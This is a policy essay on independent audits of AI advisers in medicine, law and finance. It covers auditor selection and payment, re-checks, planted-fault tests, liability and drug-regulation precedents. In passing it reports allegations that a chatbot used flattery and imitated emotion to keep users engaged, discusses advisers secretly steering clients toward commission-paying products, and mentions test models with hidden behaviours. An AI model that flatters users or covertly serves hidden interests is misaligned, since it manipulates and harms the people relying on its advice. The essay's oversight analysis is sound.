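The women then went to court over what TÜV Rheinland had owed them. In one patient's case, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court dismissed her claim the same year. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and the country's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, eleven years after the implants left the market, the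 Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent for part of the period.

An auditor of an AI adviser should look for the equivalent of PIP's invoices, such as a clinic's bills from the developer of its chatbot's model. The bills may show that the chatbot has been calling a cheaper model than the one that passed the audit, even if the clinic's system documents still list the audited model.

TRUSTe, an American company that certified websites' privacy practices, told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In 2014 the FTC charged that it had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. The websites paid for their seals and had no reason to complain about a skipped check, and visitors couldn't tell that it had been skipped.

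The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Companies that people have reason to distrust gain the most from a seal, so they will be the first to buy one if the checks are weak. An audit badge on an obscure investment chatbot could then become a warning sign.

### Who selects and who pays

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on them. There are several possibilities:

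| Who pays | Who selects | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Quick, and needs no new law | The auditor depends on the client's goodwill |
| Developers, through fixed fees into a pool | A random draw among qualified auditors | Leniency wins no extra work | Someone has to run the pool and set adequate fees |
| Hospitals, banks and law firms that use the product | The users, jointly | They want to know about errors | A bank may not want to find bias in its own favour |
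| An insurer | The insurer | Serious errors cost it money | Steering clients to costly products may lead to few claims |
| Taxpayers | A public agency | Independence from the industry's money | The budget depends on politics |

Some evidence suggests that who pays a rating agency affects its ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

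The pool with a random draw has the strongest evidence behind it and suits AI advisers that many people use without a professional. The audit fee has to be realistic. At $450,000 per audit, the middle of Brundage and colleagues' range for their lowest assurance level, auditing 50 products once a year would cost $22.5 million. A flat charge that OpenAI would barely notice would ruin a start-up with a small legal chatbot, so it would make sense to base each developer's contribution on its revenue or number of users. Auditors should still get the same fee for the same work.

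Choosing auditors at random is less useful if only two firms can test a cancer chatbot. Changing auditors every year also wastes effort when each new one has to learn a complicated product from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. An overseer could randomly assign an auditor for three years and bar the developer from ending the contract early.

Buyers' money, like the second-party checks in the first section, would work better for tests of accuracy than for tests of loyalty.

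### Jobs, re-checks and lawsuits

An auditor who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a conflict of interest even if a pooled fund pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for auditors joining developers and for developers' staff becoming auditors. California's new law on AI auditors drops most of this protection. A cooling-off period of one year for whoever signs the report and six months for the rest of the team would cover the worst cases without putting off too many recruits. Arthur Andersen's fees from Enron for both auditing and consulting are also a good argument for keeping the two separate.

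Re-checks are probably the best value. If an overseer repeats a random 20% of audits, an auditor that fakes one report has a 20% chance of having it re-checked, and one that fakes ten has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Re-checks would be easier for software than for factories, whose emissions can change in a week, because the overseer can keep a working copy of the product and run the same cases on it. Answers vary between runs, so the overseer should compare error rates, not individual replies.

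The overseer can also test auditors on products with faults it has planted. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. This is easier to do with a chatbot than with a chimney. The overseer could send every applicant an investment adviser that steers six percentage points more of its clients towards a product that pays a commission, and refuse to license applicants who miss the fault. AuditBench's models with hidden behaviours serve a similar purpose.

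Lawsuits are a slower remedy, as PIP's patients learned. People who rely on an audit usually have no contract with the auditor. Since *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which New York's highest court feared unlimited claims from an unlimited number of people, American courts have been wary of holding accountants liable for carelessness to everyone who reads their opinions. The fear is reasonable. An auditor held liable for missing a fault that cost 1,000 users $50,000 each would owe $50 million, more than 100 times the fee in the example above. Auditors facing that risk would refuse difficult products or keep their reports vague to avoid being wrong.

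An auditor with nothing to lose has little reason to be careful. A workable compromise might be to make auditors liable for negligence up to a fixed multiple of their fee, with no cap for fraud, and require them to carry insurance. Injured users would also keep their claims against the developer and deployer, who control the product and earn most of the money.

### Publication and outside researchers

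The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), an American digital rights organisation, recommends that auditors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. Desai adds that readers need to know what the auditor left out. A developer may have good reasons to keep its code and security flaws private, and the test cases have to stay secret, but this doesn't justify hiding the error rate, the results of loyalty tests or who paid for the audit.

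Audits that went badly also have to be published, or developers will withhold them, as at least one vendor did with Vals's legal research test. Auditors could prevent this by entering each audit in a public register before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The report, or a note that the company stopped the audit, would then have to appear by a set date.

The PCAOB is more lenient. It publishes its criticism of an audit firm's quality control only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem within 12 months, as it did with one firm in PCAOB (2026). This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, and it may work well for supervising auditors. The same delay wouldn't suit a chatbot that underestimates how severe asthma attacks are, because patients would keep using it for a year without knowing about the fault.

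Even a well-paid official auditor can miss what an outsider finds. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of face recognition. The US government's standards institute tested such software regularly for years, but measured differences between demographic groups only after researchers outside government had published their own audit. It then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Similarly, university researchers whom OpenAI hadn't hired revealed ChatGPT Health's trouble with asthma.

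Raji and colleagues criticise laws that give access only to academics or a single agency, and want a wider range of outsiders to have it. These outsiders need legal protection because a developer's terms of service may forbid their tests. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow good practice, which seems right for someone testing a live medical service. Protection should not also depend on the developer's permission, because the developer could then choose its own auditors.

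### An overseer for AI auditors

Someone has to run the draw, the re-checks and the register. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body like the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* also proposes a central body for accreditation and funding, because companies now either test their own systems or choose the outside tester.

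CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system might overlook the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on hiring software as an example of an audit requirement too narrow to change much. An overseer would also change little if it only checked whether auditors had filled in the right forms, or if its criteria covered cyberattacks but not advice.

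The PCAOB's recent history is the main argument against relying on one overseer. A levy gave it a steady income, but the SEC approves its budget and appoints its board, so a change of government can weaken it within months. Long fixed terms for board members would help a little, but publishing the results of every re-check would help more, because journalists and researchers could then see if the checks stopped.

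The alternative is to leave the choice to the market, with developers picking auditors whom customers trust. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, describes its members engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That is sensible for research, and it lets developers direct scarce experts to the hardest problems. But a developer that chooses the time and depth can also avoid an embarrassing result. The market would discourage this only if customers punished the developer for it, and most customers can't compare audits.

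### Who could do the work

Very few organisations can currently test an AI system and judge its medical, legal or financial advice. University teams such as those behind NOHARM include doctors and computer scientists, but they do research, and clinics can't order audits from them. Vals AI tests legal and financial tools, mostly on tasks that professionals do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Many assessors are small enough to depend financially on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

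Accountants are the obvious candidates to fill the gap because they have large firms, independence rules and long practice in judging evidence. They have started to do so. Desai describes a joint product from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls in areas such as data security, with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter.

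An accountant can confirm that a clinic runs the model it says it runs and that somebody reads the urgent messages, but can't tell whether a wheezing patient should go to hospital tonight. Desai, whose own firm comes from the accounting tradition, accepts that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the expertise they lack. For a triage chatbot, an accounting firm could check the records, a technical firm could run the tests and emergency doctors could set the pass mark.

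The doctors' time would be manageable if auditors shared a set of rated cases. At NOHARM's rate, 3,000 cases would need about 380,000 ratings. At a minute each, those would take about 6,300 hours, or about three years' work for one doctor. No start-up could pay for this alone, but an overseer could spread the cost over 100 products, keep the cases secret and replace some of them every year. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to build up assessors through grants and competitions, and a shared set of cases would be a good use of such money.

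Accountants could contribute more to tests of loyalty. They already trace who pays whom, and the paired test for commissions needs no panel of doctors or planners. But the four large accounting firms sell consulting to many of the banks and technology companies they would audit, so an overseer would have to bar them from auditing those clients. That would leave the smaller firms, and the PCAOB still finds about a third of the audits it inspects at two of the largest of these to be deficient.

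## Arguments for and against setting standards before harm accumulates

An overseer, a pool of audit fees and 3,000 shared test cases would cost a lot of money, and developers would have to wait for results before releasing their products. Nobody has yet shown that AI advisers do more harm than good. ZwillGen calls preemptive standards essential for fiduciary roles but doesn't explain why regulators couldn't wait for more evidence. The case for acting early depends on several claims, some much stronger than others.

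### Clients often can't judge the advice

Someone who follows bad advice about her pension may never find out, because she can't see how she would have done with better advice. Economists call services like this credence goods, meaning that customers often can't judge their quality even after buying them. Bad advisers therefore don't reliably lose customers, so competition does little to improve the advice.

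The history of medicines suggests that professionals can be fooled too. Between 1938 and 1962, American drug makers had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. The FDA later had experts review the drugs from that period. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had prescribed many of them for years.

Some advice does get quick feedback. A tax office will correct a bad return, and a judge will reject a hopeless motion. The claim also supports outside checks in general, not specifically checks before release. A consumer organisation could test chatbots already on the market.

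### One fault reaches many people

A lawyer who misunderstands settlement law misleads her own clients, while a chatbot with the same misunderstanding misleads everyone who asks it about the subject. This wider reach doesn't by itself make the chatbot more dangerous. If 1,000 doctors each see 1,000 patients and make a serious error with 1% of them, 10,000 patients get bad advice. One chatbot that advises a million patients with the same error rate also gives bad advice to 10,000.

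Auditing software is much better value than auditing people because its errors cost less to find and fix. An auditor would have to examine the doctors one by one but could examine the chatbot once, for $450,000, or 45 cents per patient. The developer could then correct the fault for everyone in one update.

AI advisers are easy to correct, which is also an argument for waiting. A fault that takes a day to fix does less damage than a faulty hip implant, though it can keep doing harm until someone notices it.

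### Disloyal advice produces few complaints

Suppose an adviser steers a million clients into a fund that costs each of them an extra $30 a year. Together they lose $30 million a year, but no client has much reason to notice, let alone hire a lawyer. For this reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits can't hold companies to account on their own, even if Congress gives users a right to sue.

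The same problem undermines a policy of waiting for evidence of harm. A regulator that waited for complaints about disloyal advice might never receive any, and might take their absence as a good sign. This is the most convincing reason for acting early, because it doesn't depend on a guess about how bad the advice is. An auditor can still run a paired test for commissions after release, but by then the deployer may have been earning commissions for a year and want to keep them.

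### Business models become harder to change

Genasci Smith and colleagues compare AI agents to early smartphones. The first versions of Apple's and Google's phone software left users' data largely open to app developers. The companies restricted access only after several years, a series of privacy scandals and action by the FTC. By then, data brokers had built a business on information from phones, including people's locations. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect that protections for users of AI agents will likewise become harder to introduce as companies come to depend on not having them.

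The example shows that delay did harm, but also that late standards can work, since Apple and Google eventually gave users more control. Britain banned commissions on retail investment advice at the end of 2012, after advisers had relied on them for decades. Around the same time, several large banks stopped advising customers with small savings. A regulator can change an established business model, but some clients may lose their adviser in the process.

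### Lawsuits come late

The usual alternative to a preemptive standard is to let people sue after an injury. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which approach controls a risk better. For AI advisers, they point in different directions:

| Shavell's factor | How it applies to AI advisers | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The developer knows its model, and the deployer its commissions, better than any agency does | Liability |
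| Ability to pay for the harm | OpenAI can pay for most individual injuries, but a start-up may not be able to | Regulation of small companies |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Many clients don't notice the harm or can't prove what caused it | Regulation |
| Administrative costs | Courts deal only with disputes, while auditors have to examine good products too | Liability |

Developers have less financial reason to prevent harm when they are likely to escape a lawsuit. Suppose a developer could spend $600 to prevent a client from losing $1,000. The fix would be worth its cost, but if only one in 20 such clients sues and wins, the developer can expect to pay an average of $50 per client, so it saves money by leaving the fault alone.

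It is also hard to prove that medical advice caused harm. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to rest, and he stays at home and dies, his family has to show that he would otherwise have gone to hospital and that treatment would have saved him. His own reluctance to see a doctor may explain his staying home equally well.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause. A company with $500,000 can lose only $500,000, even if its chatbot does $5 million of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Liability works worst on small companies, which are also the least able to afford an audit.

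In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Neither reduces risk by the right amount on its own, because regulators know too little and injurers may escape paying for the harm they cause. For AI advisers, this suggests setting a short list of requirements before release and relying on lawsuits for harms the requirements miss.

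### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts are now receiving cases about harmful advice. Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed on 23 October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California's suit in November is about safeguards in the development of AI. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

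OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The Florida Attorney General's complaint includes the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, in 2025. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. The court has yet to hear OpenAI's side in full. If the allegation is true, an auditor with a list of common drug combinations might have caught the fault before release. The first lawsuit over his death came about a year after he died.

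The complaint's use of research is less careful. It cites the experiment by Bean and colleagues as showing that AI misdiagnosed people as often as they would have misdiagnosed themselves. But the problems arose mainly in users' conversations with the chatbots, so a more accurate model might not have helped.

These lawsuits are weak evidence on whether AI advisers do more harm than good, because states choose the worst cases and nobody has counted the people whom ChatGPT persuaded to go to hospital in time. The suits are better evidence that liability works slowly. They also rely largely on consumer protection law, so OpenAI's claims about its products matter as much as the quality of the advice. The eight states' nearest claim to disloyalty is that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people using its products.

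### Two drug laws that followed disasters

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, in a poisonous relative of antifreeze to sell it as a liquid that children would take. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* counts 105 deaths from the product. The law didn't require anyone to test a medicine for toxicity before selling it. The FDA could seize the liquid only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Like the FTC with DoNotPay, the FDA could act against the claim but not the lack of testing.

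A bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history of the 1938 act. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that most disagreements about the bill had been resolved by 1937. Congress passed it within months of the deaths, requiring manufacturers to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster is an imperfect argument for acting early, because it also changed what the pending drug bill required of manufacturers. If Congress had passed the bill in 1936, the law might not have included the rule that would have saved those patients, which required drug makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

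The 1938 law later helped prevent a disaster that its drafters hadn't imagined. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe from 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly asked the American distributor for better evidence of safety, so the drug never went on general sale in the United States. She could do this because the law required evidence of safety in general. A law that only banned certain solvents would have let thalidomide through. Preemptive standards for AI advisers may also last longer if they require evidence of safety and loyalty without specifying every test.

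In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress strengthened the law and required drug makers to prove that their products worked.

### What stricter drug laws cost

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had greatly reduced innovation. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before 1962 to about 16 afterwards. His critics replied that the decline had started earlier and also occurred in other countries. Some of the missing drugs would probably have been useless, as many of the older ones turned out to be.

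Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, where new drugs often arrived sooner. He estimated that practolol, a British heart drug, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But British doctors discovered that it could damage patients' eyes and abdomens, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use. Other drugs of the same type did save lives, so Wardell was right that delay does harm, although practolol was a poor example.

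A better measurement comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to new drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the years of life lost to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and companies later withdrew for safety reasons was about 56,000. Even the lowest estimate of the years saved is two and a half times that number.

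These figures concern how long a review takes, not whether there should be one. The 1992 law kept the requirement to prove that drugs were safe and effective. By analogy, slow AI audits can do more harm than they prevent, and hiring enough auditors may matter as much as writing good criteria.

### What patients might lose by waiting

The best evidence on the benefits lost by delaying AI advisers comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its medical records system. It runs in the background, checks what the clinician types, and displays a red alert if it finds a serious problem.

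*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to Penda clinicians with and without an AI tool. According to independent doctors who reviewed the records, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At Penda alone, that would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year, or 3,600 in 60 days. Staff of Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, wrote the study.

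Fewer errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that chance could explain.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then tested this more rigorously in a randomised trial. In 2025, the researchers gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, followed patients for 14 days and had experts judge whether treatment had failed. It failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the tool. Neither difference was statistically significant.

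The trial did find better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. The tool cost four cents per patient and reduced spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents. But experts rated 4.2% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

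Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so a 60-day delay would affect about 60,000 visits. If the trial's results applied to all of them, the delay would most likely cause about 300 extra treatment failures, but the figure could range from 780 extra to 60 fewer. The tool used GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer model might do better.

Penda's patients had a clinician, but people elsewhere may have no adviser at all. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got no help or not enough with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A chatbot that makes mistakes could still be useful to a tenant who would otherwise go to court unprepared. This argument applies to fewer users than its supporters often suggest, because the surveys in the first section indicate that many chatbot users have other help.

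### How an early standard can go wrong

An early standard may require the wrong test. Penda first planned for its tool to check a clinician's decisions as the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. In another early version, dismissing one red alert could trigger another. Penda found these problems by watching clinicians use the tool. Testing the tool on written cases would not have revealed either problem, and a law that required a high score on such a test might have led Penda to spend its time on the score.

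The Accounting Today opinion piece *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* argues that AI can be audited despite how quickly it changes. It compares this to bank audits, which test the controls over the whole system rather than every transaction. It also says that the accounting profession should build AI audits before a disaster rather than after one, as it did with company accounts.

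That answer is good for payments, version records and conflicts of interest, which change less than models do, but less convincing for medical advice, because a company can have excellent controls and still have a chatbot that underestimates the severity of asthma. The article's other proposal would be easier to introduce early. Each developer would publish a standard document, as a company selling shares does, stating what its system can do, where it fails and what an independent body has verified. The developer would be liable for false statements.

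Early standards also favour large companies. A $450,000 audit costs less than half a cent per user for a chatbot with 100 million users, but $90 per user for a legal chatbot with 5,000. Charging developers by revenue, as suggested in the previous section, would help, but they would still have to prepare documents and answer an auditor's questions. For a company with three employees, that work may be a greater burden than the fee.

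Existing professions also have an interest in the outcome, as they did in the ban on unauthorised legal practice. Doctors and lawyers who help write the criteria for AI advisers could protect their income by requiring software to match a specialist, even if its users would otherwise search the web. Regulators need professionals' knowledge to recognise a serious error, but someone outside the professions should decide what the software is compared with. Tests of loyalty are harder to misuse this way because software doesn't have to match a professional to pass them.

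Finally, people may trust a certified adviser too much. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of cases and its users ignore half of it, so 1% of cases lead to harm. An audit then cuts the rate of dangerous advice to 1%. If the certificate leads users to follow all the advice, 1% of cases still lead to harm. If they ignore a fifth of the dangerous advice, the rate of harm falls to 0.8%. Certificates that state exactly what the auditor tested should reduce this effect, though many users won't read them.

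### When is an audit worth the delay?

A simple model can show what the disagreement depends on. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured most of the numbers. An audit before release is worthwhile if

*p · s · h · D* > (1 − *p*) · *b* · *T*

The expected harm that an audit before release prevents, *pshD*, can be weighed against the expected loss from waiting, (1 − *p*)*bT*. Here *p* is the chance that the system is harmful, and *s* is the chance that the audit catches it. Without the audit, a harmful system would do harm *h* each day for the *D* days until somebody found out. If the system is good, clients lose its daily benefit *b* for the *T* days that the audit takes.

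Suppose a harmful system does as much harm each day as a good one does good, the audit catches 70% of harmful systems, the harm would otherwise stay hidden for a year, and the audit takes 60 days. The break-even value of *p* is then

60 ÷ (60 + 0.7 × 365) = 60 ÷ 315.5 ≈ 19%

The audit is therefore worth the delay if the chance that the system is harmful is above about 19%. Changing one assumption at a time can move this figure a long way:

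| Change from the example | Break-even chance that the system is harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| People would notice the harm within 30 days | 74% |
| The harm would stay hidden for three years | 7% |
| The audit takes 14 days | 5% |
| The audit takes 180 days | 41% |
| The audit catches only 20% of harmful systems | 45% |
| A harmful system does ten times as much harm as a good one does good | 2% |

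Much of the disagreement about early standards is about how long harm stays hidden. Someone thinking of fabricated court citations may rightly expect people to find faults quickly, while someone thinking of commissions that skew financial advice may rightly expect the harm to continue unnoticed for years.

The model treats a system as either harmful or good, but most AI advisers will be useful and have some faults. Suppose an adviser provides 100 units of benefit a day, or 90 if it has a particular fault. If the fault exists, an audit with a 70% chance of catching it saves an average of 0.7 × 10 × 365 = 2,555 units over the year. A 60-day delay loses 60 × 90 = 5,400 units, so the audit isn't worth the delay even if the fault is certain to exist. If the audit takes a week, it is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above about 27%. This favours quick tests before release, such as the paired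 test for commissions, and longer ones during a staged release.

The daily benefit also depends on what people use in the meantime. If a developer wants to replace a chatbot's model, clients can keep using the old version during the audit. They lose only the improvement, which may be small. People lose much more by waiting when a product would give them help they have never had.

The model leaves out the audit's fee and the chance that the audit rejects a good product, both of which make audits less attractive. It also leaves out deterrence, which makes them more attractive, because a developer that expects a test for commissions may never add the bias.

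### Should a certificate protect the developer?

Supporters of a legal shield for certified developers, like the presumption that California dropped from SB 813, argue that companies need a reason to volunteer for audits and deserve some credit for passing. But an injured client could lose her case because of an audit that never tested for the fault that hurt her. A shield also weakens liability when it is most useful, which is when auditors miss a fault.

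American device law already has a version of this shield. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, blocks many state-law lawsuits over a device's safety. In 1996 the court had refused the same protection to a device cleared through the much lighter 510(k) process. It makes sense for legal protection to depend on the depth of the review, but the protection in *Riegel* is harsh for injured patients.

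A narrower legal shield might cover only the audited version and the faults the auditor tested for. If a triage chatbot passed a test with 3,000 asthma cases, its developer could use the result in a lawsuit about asthma but not in one about a drug combination. A company that concealed a commission from the auditor should get no protection. Even a narrow shield would be dangerous if developers could choose their own auditors, because they would be choosing them to get legal protection as well as a good report.

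### Licensing the engineers

The state could license the people who build AI products instead of certifying the products. Sharma, a legal scholar, proposed in 2025 that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to train, show that they were competent, and follow technical and ethical rules. If they broke the rules, they would risk losing their livelihood. Tribunals of fellow professionals would investigate complaints.

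Sharma gives the example of the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for COVID-19, some of which they built, tested and released within four weeks. Researchers later concluded that none of the tools they had studied was ready for patients. A licensed engineer would have had a personal reason to refuse to release such a tool. A licensed engineer would also have a reason to refuse to build an adviser that secretly favored the employer's own annuities, and such refusals could stop a disloyal design before there was anything to audit.

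But a bank employee can add a preference for annuities to a system prompt in one sentence, without an engineer's help. Licences also work best when a profession agrees on what good practice is. Sharma replies that professional institutions would help engineers reach that agreement, which may be true but would take years. She also recognises that a licensed profession can restrict competition, as lawyers have done. Licensing might be a useful addition to audits in the long run, but it wouldn't help clients soon.

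### Insurers and vendors' own labels

An insurer that pays for a product's mistakes has good reason to inspect it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began insuring American boilers in 1866 and sent its own inspectors, decades before most states had boiler codes. A medical malpractice insurer could similarly require a clinic to test its triage chatbot and keep a nurse on duty.

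Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard insurance forms in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion makes an injured client less likely to be paid and removes the insurer's reason to inspect. Even without an exclusion, some harms, such as being sold a slightly overpriced fund, usually don't lead to a claim the way a boiler explosion does.

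Vendors have started writing their own standards. In May 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced what it calls "fiduciary-grade" AI, based on five principles: authoritative sources, confidentiality by design, involvement of qualified experts, access to the right context, and reasoning that a professional can check. Some would make good audit criteria. For instance, an auditor could check whether every important statement cites a source that a lawyer can find.

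The announcement describes no outside body that verifies any of this. Thomson Reuters sells curated legal content, and its first principle rules out relying on general information from the open internet, so the standard suits its own products. Thomson Reuters also states that professionals remain responsible for the advice. Although the label has "fiduciary" in its name, none of the five principles forbids conflicts of interest, so a research tool could meet them all and still recommend its publisher's textbooks to lawyers.

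### Standards with an end date

A legislature worried about locking in the wrong test could give its standard an expiry date. There is a precedent in American drug review, where the fee system that began in 1992 lapses unless Congress renews it every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates new deadlines and goals with the industry. Two or three years would suit AI advisers better, since the models change much faster.

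An end date is useful only if somebody collects the evidence needed for the decision. The law could require auditors to report how long each audit took, which faults they found and which turned up later. After two years, legislators would have measured values for several numbers in the break-even model. If a four-option multiple-choice test had failed many good chatbots and passed bad ones, the overseer could replace it.

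The law should also limit the delay. If auditors haven't finished within 30 days, for example, the developer could begin a staged release to a few hundred clients, with professionals reading the answers before clients see them. The overseer would then have a reason to recruit enough auditors, and a developer with a good product would know the longest it might have to wait.

If a standard has an expiry date, companies that dislike it may wait for it to lapse or lobby against its renewal, and developers who expect it to lapse may put off expensive changes. Legislators also often renew laws without looking at the evidence. The requirements most likely to be worth keeping, such as disclosing commissions and testing their effect, could be permanent from the start. Only the medical, legal and financial tests most likely to change would have end dates.
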